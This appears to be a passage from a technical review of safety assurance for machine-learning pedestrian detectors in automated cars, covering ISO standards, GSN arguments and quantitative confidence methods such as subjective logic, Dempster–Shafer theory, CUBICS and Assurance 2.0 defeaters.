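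- Class II covers technology for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can name the properties it needs and find additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- Class III covers technology for which nobody can yet identify such properties and methods.

Usage levels describe what the AI does. The examples here are illustrations for an automated car.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
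|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but makes no such decisions | A network that reports a dirty camera for diagnosis |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that makes automatic decisions | A program that helps write braking software |
| B2 | A development tool for a function that makes none | A program that helps write a diagnostic routine |
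| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it | A comfort system whose mistakes make a guard brake more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A well-isolated music assistant |

The tyre classifier seems to belong in Class II, because its developers had to add a study of the surroundings and an assurance case to the usual ISO 26262 process. The city pedestrian detector is harder to place. It belongs in Class II if the available tests and proofs are enough, but Burton and Herd's conclusion about highly uncertain tasks and systems suggests Class III. The class definitions don't settle this disagreement. A network's class also depends on the state of research, so a better verification method could move an unchanged network from Class III to Class II.

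The usage levels are more immediately useful because a designer can change a network's level. Giving the safety function to a separate guard moves the network from A1 to C, which reduces what the safety case must show about the network.

TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to add them. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series covers all types of AI, gives specific details on machine learning, and considers how security threats can affect safety. Work on Part 1, which contains the requirements, began in February 2025, according to DIN's German project entry, *Artificial intelligence*. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a set of worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Carmakers also have ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024,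 which Chen and colleagues describe as a safety lifecycle for AI in road vehicles, from identifying hazards to monitoring the model in use.

### Safer and demonstrably safer

Supporters of large models reasonably reply that if a bigger model handles unusual streets better, rejecting it because nobody can explain it could lead to more deaths. Waymo argues that a few large models work better than many small modules, which become impossible to maintain as the system grows, and that large models learn from huge data sets what engineers would otherwise have to guess.

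The simulator results support part of this. On the benchmark of 220 short routes, SimLingo succeeded 67% of the time, while UniAD, an older model that does detect and track objects before planning, succeeded 16% of the time. The difference in architecture doesn't explain the whole gap. When Renz and colleagues retrained another older model on their own data and retuned its controller, its success rate rose from 20% to 38%.

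Model size alone made little difference. A version of SimLingo without language abilities, whose transformer was about a tenth the size of the full model's language model, also succeeded on 67% of routes. Pretraining mattered much more. Using a vision component pretrained on internet-scale images and text raised the smaller version's score on CARLA's official leaderboard from 0.45 to 6.87 out of 100. This complicates a safety case because the data that helped most are also the hardest to check for relevance and gaps.

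Benchmark scores also transfer badly from one test to another. A driving model called TransFuser scored 66 on the first version of that leaderboard and, without retraining, 0.58 on the second, harder version. Guan and colleagues conclude that progress in architecture is hard to interpret without consistent tests.

Evidence from real roads can't settle the question yet. Waymo's record shows that a system with large learned models can crash much less often than human drivers, but it also has several kinds of sensor, detailed maps and a checking layer. Nobody has published a comparable crash rate for a driverless fleet that relies on a single end-to-end model. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that competitors' growing reliance on such models introduces risks, because even the best models "still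 hallucinate". The concern is reasonable, but it comes from a company with a competing design.

A model can be safer without anyone being able to show it, although better performance makes safety easier to show. Suppose a car may fail in at most one of 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, so that under the 3 ÷ p rule it must complete 30,000 test encounters without a failure. As with driving records, a model only twice as good as required would usually not pass, even if engineers could explain it easily. An opaque model 20 times as good as required would have an 86% chance of passing. Engineers can run the test without understanding either model, and the opaque one is the better choice.

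If the limit is one failure in 10 million encounters, the same test would need 30 million encounters, which no developer could stage before release. The opaque model may still be ten times safer, but the developer could no longer show this by testing. The developer would need other grounds for confidence, such as the tyre classifier's geometry. Nobody has found a model for detecting pedestrians in a city that provides such grounds and also performs well enough.

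## How doubt is carried from the evidence to the top claim

A safety case for the city pedestrian detector rests on imperfect evidence. The miss rate comes from a limited set of test images, some of the labels on those images are wrong, and the filter for unfamiliar inputs may reject the wrong ones. Each weakness may look tolerable by itself, but an assessor has to decide how much confidence in the top claim is left given all of them. A GSN diagram shows which claims support which, but not how strongly, so it can't settle that question. Engineers can write down each doubt and argue about it, or they can turn the doubts into numbers and calculate the remaining confidence.

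### Assurance claim points

In 2011, Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly and others proposed separating the argument that a system is safe from the argument that the safety argument deserves confidence. In a GSN diagram, engineers mark each step that someone might doubt as an "assurance claim point" and attach a confidence argument to it. The doubt can concern context (whether the description of the roads is valid), a solution (whether a test report can be trusted) or an inference (whether a claim follows from its support). Each confidence argument should give grounds for believing the step, list the remaining gaps, and show that they are too small to matter.

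In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd apply this to the claim that out-of-distribution detection helps make a pedestrian detector safe. A neural network gives an answer for any image, even one very unlike its training data. Some out-of-distribution detectors flag an image when the network's scores for it are low, and the one in SMIRK flags objects that a second network can't reconstruct. The car can then slow down or rely on its other sensors.

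The context is already uncertain, because engineers can't say exactly which images count as familiar. An image of a person carrying a mattress, for example, might be unfamiliar, or it might be familiar but rare.

The evidence would be an experiment in which, to use invented numbers, a team collects 500 unfamiliar images and the filter flags 450 of them. The team chose those images, and unfamiliar images are too rare in real driving to check whether the selection is representative. When the detector misses a person in an unfamiliar image, it is also hard to tell whether the unfamiliarity caused the miss.

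The inference has a different weakness, which is that a detector can also miss dangerous things in familiar images. If unfamiliar images cause only 10% of the dangerous misses, a perfect filter still leaves the other 90%. A detector trained on plenty of rainy nights can still perform badly on them, and the filter would let those images through.

Burton and Herd suggest dedicated tests of the filter, including tests with synthetic images, and experiments to measure how often unfamiliar inputs occur and how often they lead to errors.

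### Four levels of uncertainty

Given a confidence interval of 87% to 92%, we can ask how confident we are in the interval, then how confident we are in that answer, and so on without end. To stop this regress, Burton and Herd borrow four levels of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow.

| Level | What is uncertain | The filter that flagged 450 of 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance variation in the world | Luck partly decides whether the next unfamiliar image gets through |
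| 2 | The estimate, given the evidence | The detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 87% to 92% |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | The 500 images may not resemble those the car will meet |
| 4 | Whether anyone understands the structure behind the evidence | Nobody can define "unfamiliar" precisely or say how much it contributes to misses |

At each of the four levels, uncertainty is mild if engineers know enough to make a precise judgement, such as a correct probability, and severe if they can make only a partial or subjective one. The worst case is ignorance, where they can't judge at all. An argument deserves high confidence if its uncertainty is no worse than mild at every level.

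The filter does well at levels 1 and 2 but badly at 3 and 4. Another 5,000 images chosen in the same way would narrow the interval but would not reduce the worse doubts. The scheme is most useful for showing a team which work would be wasted, but it gives no overall result. An assessor with forty claim points, six of them severe, still has to decide whether the top claim is justified, and two assessors could reasonably disagree.

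### Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory

Engineers can calculate an overall result with a Bayesian network whose nodes represent claims and sources of doubt. BMW's network, by contrast, links speeds and distances to injuries. Herd and Burton describe a version in which engineers rate each source of doubt on a five-step scale from very low to very high confidence, turn the ratings into probabilities, and use the network to calculate the probabilities of the claims above.

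For example, suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a test report is sound. If it is sound, the claim above it is 95% likely to be true, and if it isn't, the claim is 50% likely to be true. The claim then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905. The problem is that the 50% could reflect strong evidence on both sides or no evidence, and the calculation gives the same result either way.

Bayesian methods suit measurable quantities, such as a distance in metres, better than claims such as "the data set is representative". Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, consider an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway using a wing-mounted camera. A network estimates how far the nose wheel is from the centreline. They model the uncertainty in the network's errors to calculate the probability that the aircraft stays within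 its permitted offset.

Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted when evidence is missing, for example by putting 0.6 on "true", 0.1 on "false" and 0.3 on "either". Dempster's rule then combines the judgements of several sources by keeping the parts that agree and scaling them to sum to 1.

The scaling can produce badly wrong results. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that darkness caused a missed detection, another is 99% sure that clothing did, and each gives the remaining 1% to a camera fault. The camera fault is the only explanation to which both give any belief, so the rule makes it 100% certain. Audun Jøsang, who developed subjective logic, argues that the rule is sound but that people apply it to situations it doesn't fit. Subjective logic therefore has different rules for different situations.

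### What an opinion contains

In subjective logic, an opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. It also has a base rate a, the probability one would give the claim without any evidence, usually 0.5. The expected probability is b + a × u.

Engineers can estimate an opinion by judgement or calculate it from r passes and s failures. They add a fixed weight W to the two counts, call the total n, and divide each part by it:

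(b, d, u) = (r ÷ n, s ÷ n, W ÷ n)

W is usually 2, and a higher value makes the uncertainty shrink more slowly as evidence accumulates.

| Passes | Failures | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.714 | 0 | 0.286 | 85.7% |
| 40 | 0 | 0.952 | 0 | 0.048 | 97.6% |
| 39,800 | 200 | 0.99495 | 0.00500 | 0.00005 | 99.5% |

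With a base rate of 0.5, the expected pass rate is (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2), the same estimate BMW's engineers use for their sensors.

Every opinion also corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each pass rate is, with parameters α = r + aW and β = s + (1 − a)W. After 40 passes and no failures, the curve peaks at 100%, but there is still a 5% chance that the true rate is below 93%. After 39,800 passes and 200 failures, the curve is narrow and centred near 99.5%.

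When an opinion comes from counts, a belief of 0.995 concerns the next image, not the chance that the detector meets its target. That chance is the area under the curve above the target pass rate. In the last row of the table, nearly all the area lies above a pass rate of 99.4%, but only about half lies above 99.5%.

### How opinions combine

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) assigns a rule to each kind of step in a GSN argument. The formulas below are for two opinions with base rates of 0.5, and uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of belief and disbelief.

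If the claim above needs both supporting claims to be true, belief multiplies, with an extra share for cases where one claim is believed and the other uncertain:

b = b₁b₂ + (b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) ÷ 3

d = d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂

If either supporting claim is enough, belief and disbelief swap roles:

b = b₁ + b₂ − b₁b₂

d = d₁d₂ + (d₁u₂ + u₁d₂) ÷ 3

If two independent sources address the same claim, their passes and failures simply add up. Herd and colleagues call this cumulative fusion.

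An opinion based on 18 passes and no failures is (0.9, 0, 0.1), and one based on 16 passes and 2 failures is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

| How the two relate | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims needed | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Either claim enough | 0.98 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Independent support for one claim | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The same two opinions give a belief of 0.78 or 0.98, depending on how the engineer reads the diagram. GSN uses the same arrows for all three cases, so someone has to decide what each strategy means before calculating anything.

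The last row also assumes that the two sources share no evidence. If both test reports used the same images, adding the counts would count those images twice. Herd and colleagues recommend averaging the opinions in that case, which gives (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. Partial overlap is common, for instance when two metrics come from the same model, but Herd and colleagues leave a proper treatment of it to future work.

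The remaining rule, conditional deduction, covers the step from a premise to a conclusion. In ordinary probability it would be:

P(conclusion) = P(premise) × P(conclusion if premise true) + P(no premise) × P(conclusion if premise false)

Subjective logic uses opinions in place of the probabilities. An engineer has to supply two opinions for every arrow, one for when the premise is true and one for when it is false. The engineer can derive them from counts where there are data, and otherwise from expert judgement on a fixed scale.

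### A recall of 99.5% after two discounts

Recall is the share of pedestrians that a detector finds. In their paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton and colleagues use an example from Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024). A test in the example yields 39,800 passes and 200 failures, so the measured recall is 99.5%. A check of 1,000 labels finds 997 correct, and the test data have a representativeness of 99.5%.

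One can follow the doubt through with trust discounting, the rule that Herd and Burton use when one piece of evidence affects how far to trust another. If t is the belief in the source, then:

b = t × b(recall)

d = t × d(recall)

u = 1 − b − d

The belief in the labels is 997 ÷ 1,002, or 0.995. If the belief in representativeness is also 0.995, then t = 0.990, and the opinion on recall changes from (0.99495, 0.00500, 0.00005) to about (0.985, 0.005, 0.010).

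The implied recall depends on how much of the uncertain 1% is counted as success. Counting half gives 99.0%, and counting none gives 98.5%. The published result is 98.76%, which is about what counting a quarter gives. Treating every wrong label and every unrepresentative image as a missed pedestrian would give 98.7%. The expected recall falls by less than a percentage point on any of these readings.

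The lower confidence bound is a bigger problem, and in the published example it falls below the target. With the discounted opinion above, the recall the team can claim with 95% confidence drops from 99.4% to about 97.6%. With W at 2, an uncertainty of 0.01 is the uncertainty that only about 200 test images would leave, although the team tested 40,000. Testing 400,000 more would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labels and the choice of images. Dow's levels lead to the same conclusion but don't give a project manager a number to act on.

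Herd and Burton tried the method on a real network, a classifier they trained on German traffic signs. It recognised 470 of 480 test images of construction signs, a recall of 98%, with a lower bound of 95.6% for the sample size. Discounting for imperfect calibration reduced the bound to 94%. If the data covered only 99% of the specified conditions, the bound would fall to 91%, and at 90% coverage it would fall to 70%. Herd and Burton accept that someone still has to check whether the curves the method produces match the real statistical uncertainty.

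The label figure is the easier of the two inputs to obtain. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025) turn several annotators' answers into an opinion about each label. By the standard formula, if 10 of 11 people say that a box contains a person, the opinion is (0.77, 0.08, 0.15). Polling people cannot establish whether the data are representative, and a figure for representativeness such as 99.5% depends on the same incomplete description of the street that caused the doubt.

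### Perfect evidence and a belief of 0.86

Discounting concerns the evidence at the bottom of an argument. Herd and colleagues use a small GSN example to calculate how doubt in that evidence carries up to the top claim. The top claim requires two other claims to be true. The first is that a hazard has been dealt with, and it has two independent lines of support, one of which has no evidence yet. The second holds if either of two safety measures works. The whole argument rests on three items of evidence.

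For every inference, the opinion on the conclusion is set to 0.95 belief, 0 disbelief and 0.05 uncertainty if the premise is true, and to complete disbelief if it is false. Each inference therefore multiplies belief by 0.95 and adds the other 5% of it to uncertainty.

Even if the assessor fully believes all three items of evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, with 0.14 uncertain. The hazard claim is two inferences above its evidence, which leaves a belief of about 0.9. Belief in the other claim is higher, at 0.95, because that claim can be true in two ways. Combining the two claims and making the last inference lowers the belief to 0.86.

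When the evidence has more realistic beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the top claim gets (0.74, 0.05, 0.21). With no evidence, it gets (0, 0, 1), as it should.

The 0.95 is an illustrative setting, so 0.86 is not a finding about real safety cases. Setting it to 0.99 would raise the top belief to 0.97. But the example does show that better test results cannot remove doubt about the reasoning. Even with perfect evidence, a chain of ten inferences at 0.95 each would leave a belief of 0.60, and a chain of fourteen would leave it below one half. A safety case for a whole car could easily have chains that long. It would need either much stronger inferences, with reasons to back them, or several independent arguments for the same claim.

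Assumptions also fit into this scheme. A claim might hold only if rain never covers the camera lens. Engineers can attach this condition to every higher claim, or they can combine it with the claim immediately and mark it as used, so that nobody discounts for it twice. Suppose belief in the top claim is 0.74 if the assumption holds, and the claim is false otherwise. If belief in the assumption is 0.6, belief in the top claim drops to 0.6 × 0.74, or about 0.44.

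### Updating the opinion while the car drives

An opinion formed before release goes out of date as streets and software change. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, update it with safety performance indicators, a concept from the American safety standard UL 4600. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold attached to a claim. The method is for leading indicators, such as the number of uncertain detections, rather than lagging ones, such as the number of accidents.

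Herd and Heinemann's example is a network that detects traffic cones at motorway roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.7%, which gives the opinion (0.956, 0.043, 0.001). They add some uncertainty because the test data may be flawed. They then run the network in the CARLA driving simulator, where a monitor checks ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a failure if the network misses at least half the cones within a set distance.

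The update first uses cumulative fusion to add the ten new frames to the existing evidence. A second rule then moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the failures in the window, without changing the uncertainty. A few clean frames are weak evidence, but a failure may mean that the claim is wrong, so the method deliberately departs from Bayesian updating to react to failures at once.

The difference can be large. Suppose the detector fails in three frames of a ten-frame window. Adding the window to the original test counts lowers belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. The opinion based on the window alone has a disbelief of 0.25, and if the penalty moves that share of belief, belief falls to about 0.72. Without the extra uncertainty that Herd and Heinemann add at the start, the detector would then need about 11,500 clean frames to get back to 0.95, or about 20 minutes at ten frames a second.

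In the simulation, belief dropped when cones hid one another and the network missed several, then recovered slowly. A stretch without failures raised belief and reduced uncertainty. After a short night drive, much of the uncertainty remained. The method behaved as intended in these few demonstrations, but they don't test whether the updated belief predicts later failures.

The rule for counting frames also has gaps. A detector that misses two cones out of five in every frame never reaches the threshold, so belief in it would keep rising even though its recall is only 60%. A frame with no cones in range counts as a pass, so driving on a motorway without cones would strengthen the claim about detecting them. Both gaps are easy to fix. A harder problem is that the monitor gets the position of every cone from the simulator. That information isn't available on the road, so a car would have to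 rely on a substitute, such as disagreement between its sensors.

Herd and Heinemann also assume that successive windows are independent. A badly placed row of cones can spoil several windows in a row, and the method would then penalise one problem several times. This overstates the problem, which is probably better for a safety monitor than understating it.

### Keeping a separate opinion for each situation

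These methods can still produce an average that hides a weak spot. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate opinion for each. They intend the method for detectors in shadow mode, where the software runs in a moving car but does not control it.

When the car can't determine for certain which situation it is in, CUBICS splits each failure between the possible ones. For example, if the car estimates an 80% chance of rain and the detector misses a person, CUBICS counts 0.8 of a failure for the rainy situation and 0.2 for the dry one. To get an overall opinion, it weights each situation by its estimated frequency and carries the uncertainty about those frequencies into the result.

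Herd and colleagues simulated a trial with eight situations and 5,000 observations. The estimates converged on the failure rates built into the simulation and stayed more uncertain for rare situations. This checked the mathematics, since the simulation met every assumption of the method. A more informative test used YOLOv12, a standard object detector, on street images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving recordings.

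| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

People in fog at dawn or dusk make up less than 0.1% of the total, so the detector's failures there barely affect the average. Although this row contains only 22 people, it is fair evidence of a real weakness, because the 95% interval for recall runs from about 10% to 44%, well below the 65% for a clear day. The evidence would be weaker if most of the 22 appeared in the same few images. Herd and colleagues nevertheless treat the row mainly as a reason to collect more data or keep the car out of such fog.

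Combining the situations gives the same expected recall as pooling all the images, 65.3%, but 21 times the uncertainty. When the result is converted back into a Beta distribution, its 95% interval is about 63–68%, compared with about 65–66% for the pooled images. For bicycles, cars and trucks, combining the situations gave 15 to 25 times the uncertainty of pooling.

The method is fairly robust where data are plentiful. Changing the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 changed the expected recall by 0.04 percentage points on clear days and raised it from 22% to 28% in fog. Assigning images to the wrong situation distorted the estimates more. When Herd and colleagues moved clear-day results into the foggy category, the foggy estimate soon became much too high.

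The data contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gives an expected recall of 33%, with an uncertainty of 0.67. Herd and colleagues reasonably prefer this to a recall of 0% based on one image, but with only one observation, the 33% comes almost entirely from the base rate, the 50% recall assumed at the start.

Dividing situations more finely reveals more but leaves less data for each one. Twelve conditions with three values each would produce 531,441 situations, over twenty times the number of people in the test images. CUBICS also weights old and new observations equally, so the confidence it assigns to a detector can stay high after the detector has got worse. Like any table of test conditions, it can only separate situations that someone has thought to define.

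## Whether a calculated confidence figure can be trusted

Subjective logic, Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory can each produce a single figure for the top claim of a safety case, such as a belief of 0.86. An assessor who relies on that figure needs evidence that other assessors would get a similar figure for the same case, and that systems with high figures have fewer accidents. Graydon and Holloway (2016) looked for such evidence for their NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, and found very little.

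### Twelve methods and nine counterexamples

One review covered twelve methods from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or close relatives such as subjective opinions, and one used weighted averages. Nobody had offered an empirical test for ten of the twelve methods.

For one of the other two methods, 31 master's students judged example arguments. The method's answers differed from a student's by about as much as the student's own answers differed between two tries. This is encouraging, but the developers had tuned the method on the same answers. After watching a presentation on the other method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and the other eight were neutral, but their opinions don't show whether it is accurate.

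Graydon and Holloway then tried to make each method fail. They altered the developers' examples but kept the same rules and weights, so that nobody could easily accuse them of misusing the method. They got implausible results from nine methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce and one had an example that didn't suit the exercise.

In one kind of counterexample, good evidence hides bad evidence. A method by Ayoub and colleagues averages the support for claims about separate hazards. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards. According to formal proofs, engineers had eliminated 20 of them, and the top claim scored 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises for one proof, and cut the support for that hazard from 0.8 to 0.05. The top score fell only to 0.765. A pedestrian detector assessed with this method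 could get a good overall score because it works in 20 driving conditions, even if it misses almost every pedestrian in another.

The average also depends on how finely engineers divide the hazards. If they merge 19 of the proved hazards into one, the system stays the same, but the failed proof now concerns one hazard in three. Graydon and Holloway report that the score drops to 0.079, which would be too low to accept the case. They seem to have divided by the old total of 21 hazards. Dividing by three, as the method's formula requires, gives 0.56, which would probably still be high enough to accept the case. Their objection still holds after this correction, because 0.77 and 0.56 are very different scores for the same system.

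In a Bayesian network method by Zhao and colleagues, doubt about whether a list of hazards is complete barely changes the calculated confidence in safety. Their example argues that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on the list. With 85% confidence that the list is complete, confidence in safety is 89.5%. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. This problem matters especially for a car in a city, where the completeness of the list is one of the largest doubts.

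Another method combines estimates of how often failures happen and how severe they are. Graydon and Holloway describe two systems with the same set of frequencies and the same set of severities. The worst failure is extremely rare in the first system and the most common in the second. The second system is about a million times riskier, but the method gives both the same result. A questionnaire-based method includes a question about whether there is information on the competence of the people who compiled the list of hazards. Two engineers with a well-documented history of incompetence could get full marks, because the question covers only whether the information exists.

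Graydon and Holloway don't conclude that the underlying theories are wrong. A method could give a few absurd results and still be right most of the time, but its supporters would need experiments to show that. They also point out that few of the papers explain how to use the result. Even if a figure of 80% were accurate, an assessor would not know whether it was high enough to justify releasing the system.

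The subjective-logic rules of Herd and colleagues came later, so they were not among the twelve. They avoid the first problem when the top claim needs every claim below it, because they multiply instead of averaging, so one failed proof sharply lowers the result. But multiplication also gives good cases low figures. If each of 21 claims has a belief of 0.8, a disbelief of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, its expected probability is 0.85, and the expected probability that all 21 are true is 0.85²¹, or about 3%. An assessor who multiplied such figures would reject almost any large safety case, but averaging them would mean accepting some cases with a serious gap.

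### Looking for defeaters first

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply to these criticisms in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, although their own method was not among the twelve. They accept that numbers can mislead. Before the Challenger disaster, for example, managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. But words can also mislead, as when planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion had different ideas of what a "fair chance" of success meant.

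*Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out an approach in which reviewers estimate a probability only after the argument has passed two checks. They check that each claim follows from the claims below it and that they can accept those claims as true. They also search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of inference might be wrong.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a report that a detector missed a wheelchair user in a street trial. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the test images having come from a different camera. The detector may still work well, but the test no longer shows that it does.

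People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) are concerned about arguments that contain only positive support, because people are fallible and prone to confirmation bias. A defeater gives a reviewer something specific to investigate. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until the team has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a residual doubt only if its risk is negligible, or minor and under control. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code analysis program might be acceptable, but 100 might not.

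This rules out some of the counterexamples. Reviewers would reject the claim that depends on the failed proof, so they would not go on to calculate a confidence figure. They would also reject a list of hazards if they were only 0.1% sure it was complete. If they calculated a figure anyway, under Bloomfield and Rushby's approach they would multiply confidence in the list by confidence in the rest of the argument, which is 90% in this example. The result is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%.

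Their reply about dividing hazards is weaker. They call the example contrived and argue that confidence in each piece falls when engineers divide the evidence. That is true of a test campaign split into ten parts, but a formal proof about one hazard is no weaker when that hazard is listed separately. Their own formula offers a better answer because it weights each part by its share of the risk. If the 19 separate hazards together carry the same weight as the merged one, the average stays the same, though somebody still has to estimate those weights.

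The reply is also a substantial concession to the critics. The calculation is safe to use only after people have rejected the bad arguments, so they can't use the figure to decide which arguments to reject.

### What is left for probability to do

Bloomfield and Rushby use probability to compare arguments and decide where more work would help. In an example with invented numbers, they model a software test whose oracle, the means of deciding whether each result is correct, may itself be wrong. For a pedestrian detector, the oracle is the set of labels. Their assumptions imply a 98.5% probability that the software is correct before anyone runs the test, and passing raises it only to 99.5%. The test is weak because incorrect software would pass about 33% of the time. The calculation is more useful for finding the weak oracle than for producing the 99.5% figure. Requiring evidence beforehand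 that the specification is testable makes a good oracle more likely and cuts the 33% to 13%.

Their rules for combining claims also make the confidence figure depend heavily on how a reviewer reads the argument. The table applies some of these rules to three supporting claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| How the three claims support the one above | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|
| All three must be true, with unknown dependence | At least 0.55 |
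| All three must be true, and they are independent | 0.61 |
| They cover separate parts, with 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk | 0.865 |
| They address the same doubts and overlap completely | 0.90 |
| They address the same doubts independently | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150, even though the starting confidence figures are the same. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several rules when the relationship is unclear. This is sensible, but a team under pressure to release a car has an incentive to choose the rule in the last row.

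### Defeaters in a case for a self-driving car

The safety framework that Chen and colleagues developed at Warwick with Wayve applies Assurance 2.0. In their view, Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to break down a top claim so that nothing is left out, and they divide Wayve's work into stages to try to fill this gap. They also list measuring confidence, managing residual doubts and handling defeaters in practice among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0.

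Assurance 2.0 limits the positive argument to a few kinds of step, which helps to show where defeaters belong. For the city detector, a team might use them like this:

- Concretion turns "the car is safe around pedestrians" into a limit on missed pedestrians within 50 metres.
- Decomposition divides that claim by lighting and weather.
- Evidence incorporation connects a test report to a claim about what the test measured.
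- Calculation works out a miss rate from the counts.
- Substitution replaces "it finds people in the test images" with "it finds people on the street".

Most of the doubt about a learned model comes from the substitution step, even though the step looks harmless. Under Assurance 2.0, the team must attach a side claim stating when the step is valid, in this case that the images represent the street. Reviewers can then challenge that side claim with defeaters.

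Herd and Heinemann note that a defeater in a purely qualitative argument either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. Many real doubts are less clear-cut. In 2025, Herd, Kelly and colleagues therefore formalised defeaters in subjective logic, so that engineers can calculate belief, disbelief and uncertainty for an argument that still contains defeaters. *Certus* (2025) describes a language for confidence calculations that also treats confidence in a defeater as a matter of degree. Software checks the user's formulas against 12 rules for handling defeaters.

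Graded defeaters are useful while a team is building a case, because they show which open question lowers confidence the most. They are riskier in a finished case, where a team might give 10% belief to "the detector can't detect wheelchair users", accept a slightly lower figure for the top claim, and release the car. Assurance 2.0 would require the team to find out whether the detector has this flaw before releasing the car.

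### How much work the methods take

Graydon and Holloway doubted that engineers could apply some of the methods to a full-sized safety case. One of the twelve methods needs at least 51 diagram elements for every item of evidence. Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate the work that three methods require, including their own, Certus, in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*.

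Diemert and Weber took the typical size of an argument from six published cases, including one for the protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider and one for a medical ventilator. The cases have between 261 and 503 elements and average 370, of which about 99 are defeaters. They then modelled the argument as a regular tree and counted the judgements a user must make.

For a claim with n supporting claims, the Bayesian network method needs n + 2 judgements from the user: a rule for combining the supporting claims, a weight for each, and an allowance for doubt that those claims don't explain. The Dempster–Shafer method needs 2n + 3. Each item of evidence adds one judgement to the Bayesian network method and two to the Dempster–Shafer method. Certus uses nine verbal levels of belief, from "reject" to "certain". In the worst case, its user writes a rule for every combination of levels,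 which means 81 rules for two supporting claims and 729 for three.

The next table assumes that software supplies sensible defaults and that only one step in five needs the user's full attention.

| Elements in the argument | Bayesian network | Dempster–Shafer | Certus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| 120 | 161 | 247 | 131 |
| 357 | 480 | 735 | 390 |
| 615 | 827 | 1,265 | 671 |

The number of judgements grows roughly in proportion to the size of the argument. Without the defaults, an argument with 357 elements would need 971 judgements for the Bayesian network, 1,716 for Dempster–Shafer and 10,141 for Certus.

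Diemert and Weber convert the 357-element row into about 14, 26 and 13 hours of work. They chose the timings by intuition, and the results depend heavily on them. They allow five minutes for each judgement about evidence, which accounts for 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. Dempster–Shafer looks slow mainly because it needs two such judgements per item. If a user made both within the same five minutes, its total would fall from 26 hours to about 15. Five minutes is optimistic for deciding whether a set of images represents a city. If 20 of the 132 items of evidence took a working day each, they would add about 160 hours to the total for any of the methods.

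Diemert and Weber cite a 2025 survey of practitioners, which they carried out with Caleb Shortt, as evidence that the extra work confidence methods require is a key barrier to adopting them. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the survey also reports doubts about whether a nuanced assessment can be "reduced to a number" and whether the numbers are trustworthy. These opinions, like those of the 21 experts, can't show that the methods are inaccurate, but they suggest that few working engineers will test the methods voluntarily.

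*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes creating and challenging arguments by hand as laborious and error-prone, and proposes using language models to suggest defeaters instead.

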